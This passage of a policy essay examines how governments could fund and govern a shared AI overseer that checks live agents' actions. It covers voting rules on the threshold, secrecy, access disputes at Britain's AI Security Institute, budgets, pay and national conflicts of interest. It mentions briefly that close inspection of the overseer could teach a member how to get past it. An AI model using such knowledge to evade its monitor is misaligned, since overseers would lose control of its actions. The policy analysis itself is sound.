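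The laboratory's voting rules would determine who controlled the threshold. At CERN, each member has one vote however much it pays, and most decisions need a simple majority. The country that hosts the largest AI companies would probably not accept that. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, have suggested learning from Intelsat, the international satellite consortium founded in 1964. Its members voted in proportion to their investment, which gave the American representative 61% of the vote at first, but for important decisions it also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5%.

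A rule like Intelsat's would stop the largest member from loosening the threshold alone. It would also let that member, with 61% of the votes, block every attempt to tighten the threshold. A safer rule for an overseer would make the threshold harder to loosen than to tighten, for example by requiring two-thirds of the votes to loosen it and only one-third to tighten it. A minority of countries without AI companies could then tighten it until the agents became useless, perhaps to hold back foreign competitors. Requiring test results to justify any change would limit this risk.

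A jointly funded overseer would need more secrecy than CERN, which publishes its physics. Every member would want assurance that the overseer was not favouring another country's agents, but a member that inspected the model closely enough to be sure could also learn how to get past it. A small group of allies could handle this problem more easily than a global body. But such a group would leave out China, whose developers lead in open-weight models, so many of the world's agents might run without the overseer.

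### Budgets, pay and politics

A government can count avoided accidents as a return on its spending. It can also pass a law requiring developers to show the overseer their agents' actions, while other funders, such as donors, industry bodies and evaluators, can only ask developers to do so.

Britain has not yet used that power. Its AI Security Institute has found dozens of weaknesses in frontier models before their release, but it depends on the companies' goodwill for access to them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the developers shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To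 Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Another explanation, "Because they’re American companies", is quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

The institute regained access after 17 days, when the administration reversed its request (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). An interruption that long delays a pre-release test, but for an overseer that checks live agents, it would leave the agents either idle or unchecked for 17 days. The British government was paying for the institute throughout, but this did not secure its access. A British law could require access for models sold in Britain, but an American company under pressure from its own government might prefer to leave the British market.

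Changes of government can also stop projects after work has begun. In August 2024, a month after taking office, Britain's Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing that its predecessor had promised, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. The following June it revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. In the United States, Congress decides most agencies' budgets every year and often misses its deadline. Legislators can avoid this by approving several years' money at once, as they sometimes do for warships.

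Governments also struggle to match private salaries. The main US federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, far less than developers offer experienced researchers. The British institute pays less than the private sector too, but it has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Low pay may therefore matter less for work that people consider important, at least while the teams are small. Governments can also allow higher salaries by having a contractor run the lab. The US government owns Argonne National Laboratory, but a company owned by the University of Chicago runs it and can pay its scientists more than civil servants earn.

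The hardest weakness to fix is that governments want their own countries' AI developers to succeed. When the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, it gave the center the job of defending American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, as well as testing their models. An overseer under the same department would have to decide whether to block AI agents made by companies that the department was also defending abroad.

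Britain has a milder version of the same conflict. In October 2026 the government promised its AI Security Institute another £120 million, in a package that also set aside £60 million to invest in British AI companies (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The package also creates a laboratory for detecting biological threats, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million of credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. If an overseer were funded the same way, the developers would contribute up to twice as much as the government.

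The £120 million is worth about $161 million, almost exactly the price of the final training run for the smallest frontier-scale overseer. If the institute paid for that run, it would have nothing left for experiments, staff or the next version. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise it to concentrate on work where it can add something unique, such as setting standards for private testing companies, and not to become a research funder. That would be a sensible use of the money, but someone else would have to pay for the overseer.

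Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility shows that a government can pay for a body that contradicts it. Its independent forecasts of the public finances often embarrass ministers, and a 2011 law gives it a right to the government information it needs. A similar law could give an AI overseer the right to see agents' actions and prevent ministers from changing its threshold. But the office costs only a few million pounds a year, so ministers would save almost nothing by cutting its budget. An overseer that cost $1.6 billion a year would have to compete with hospitals and schools for money in every budget.
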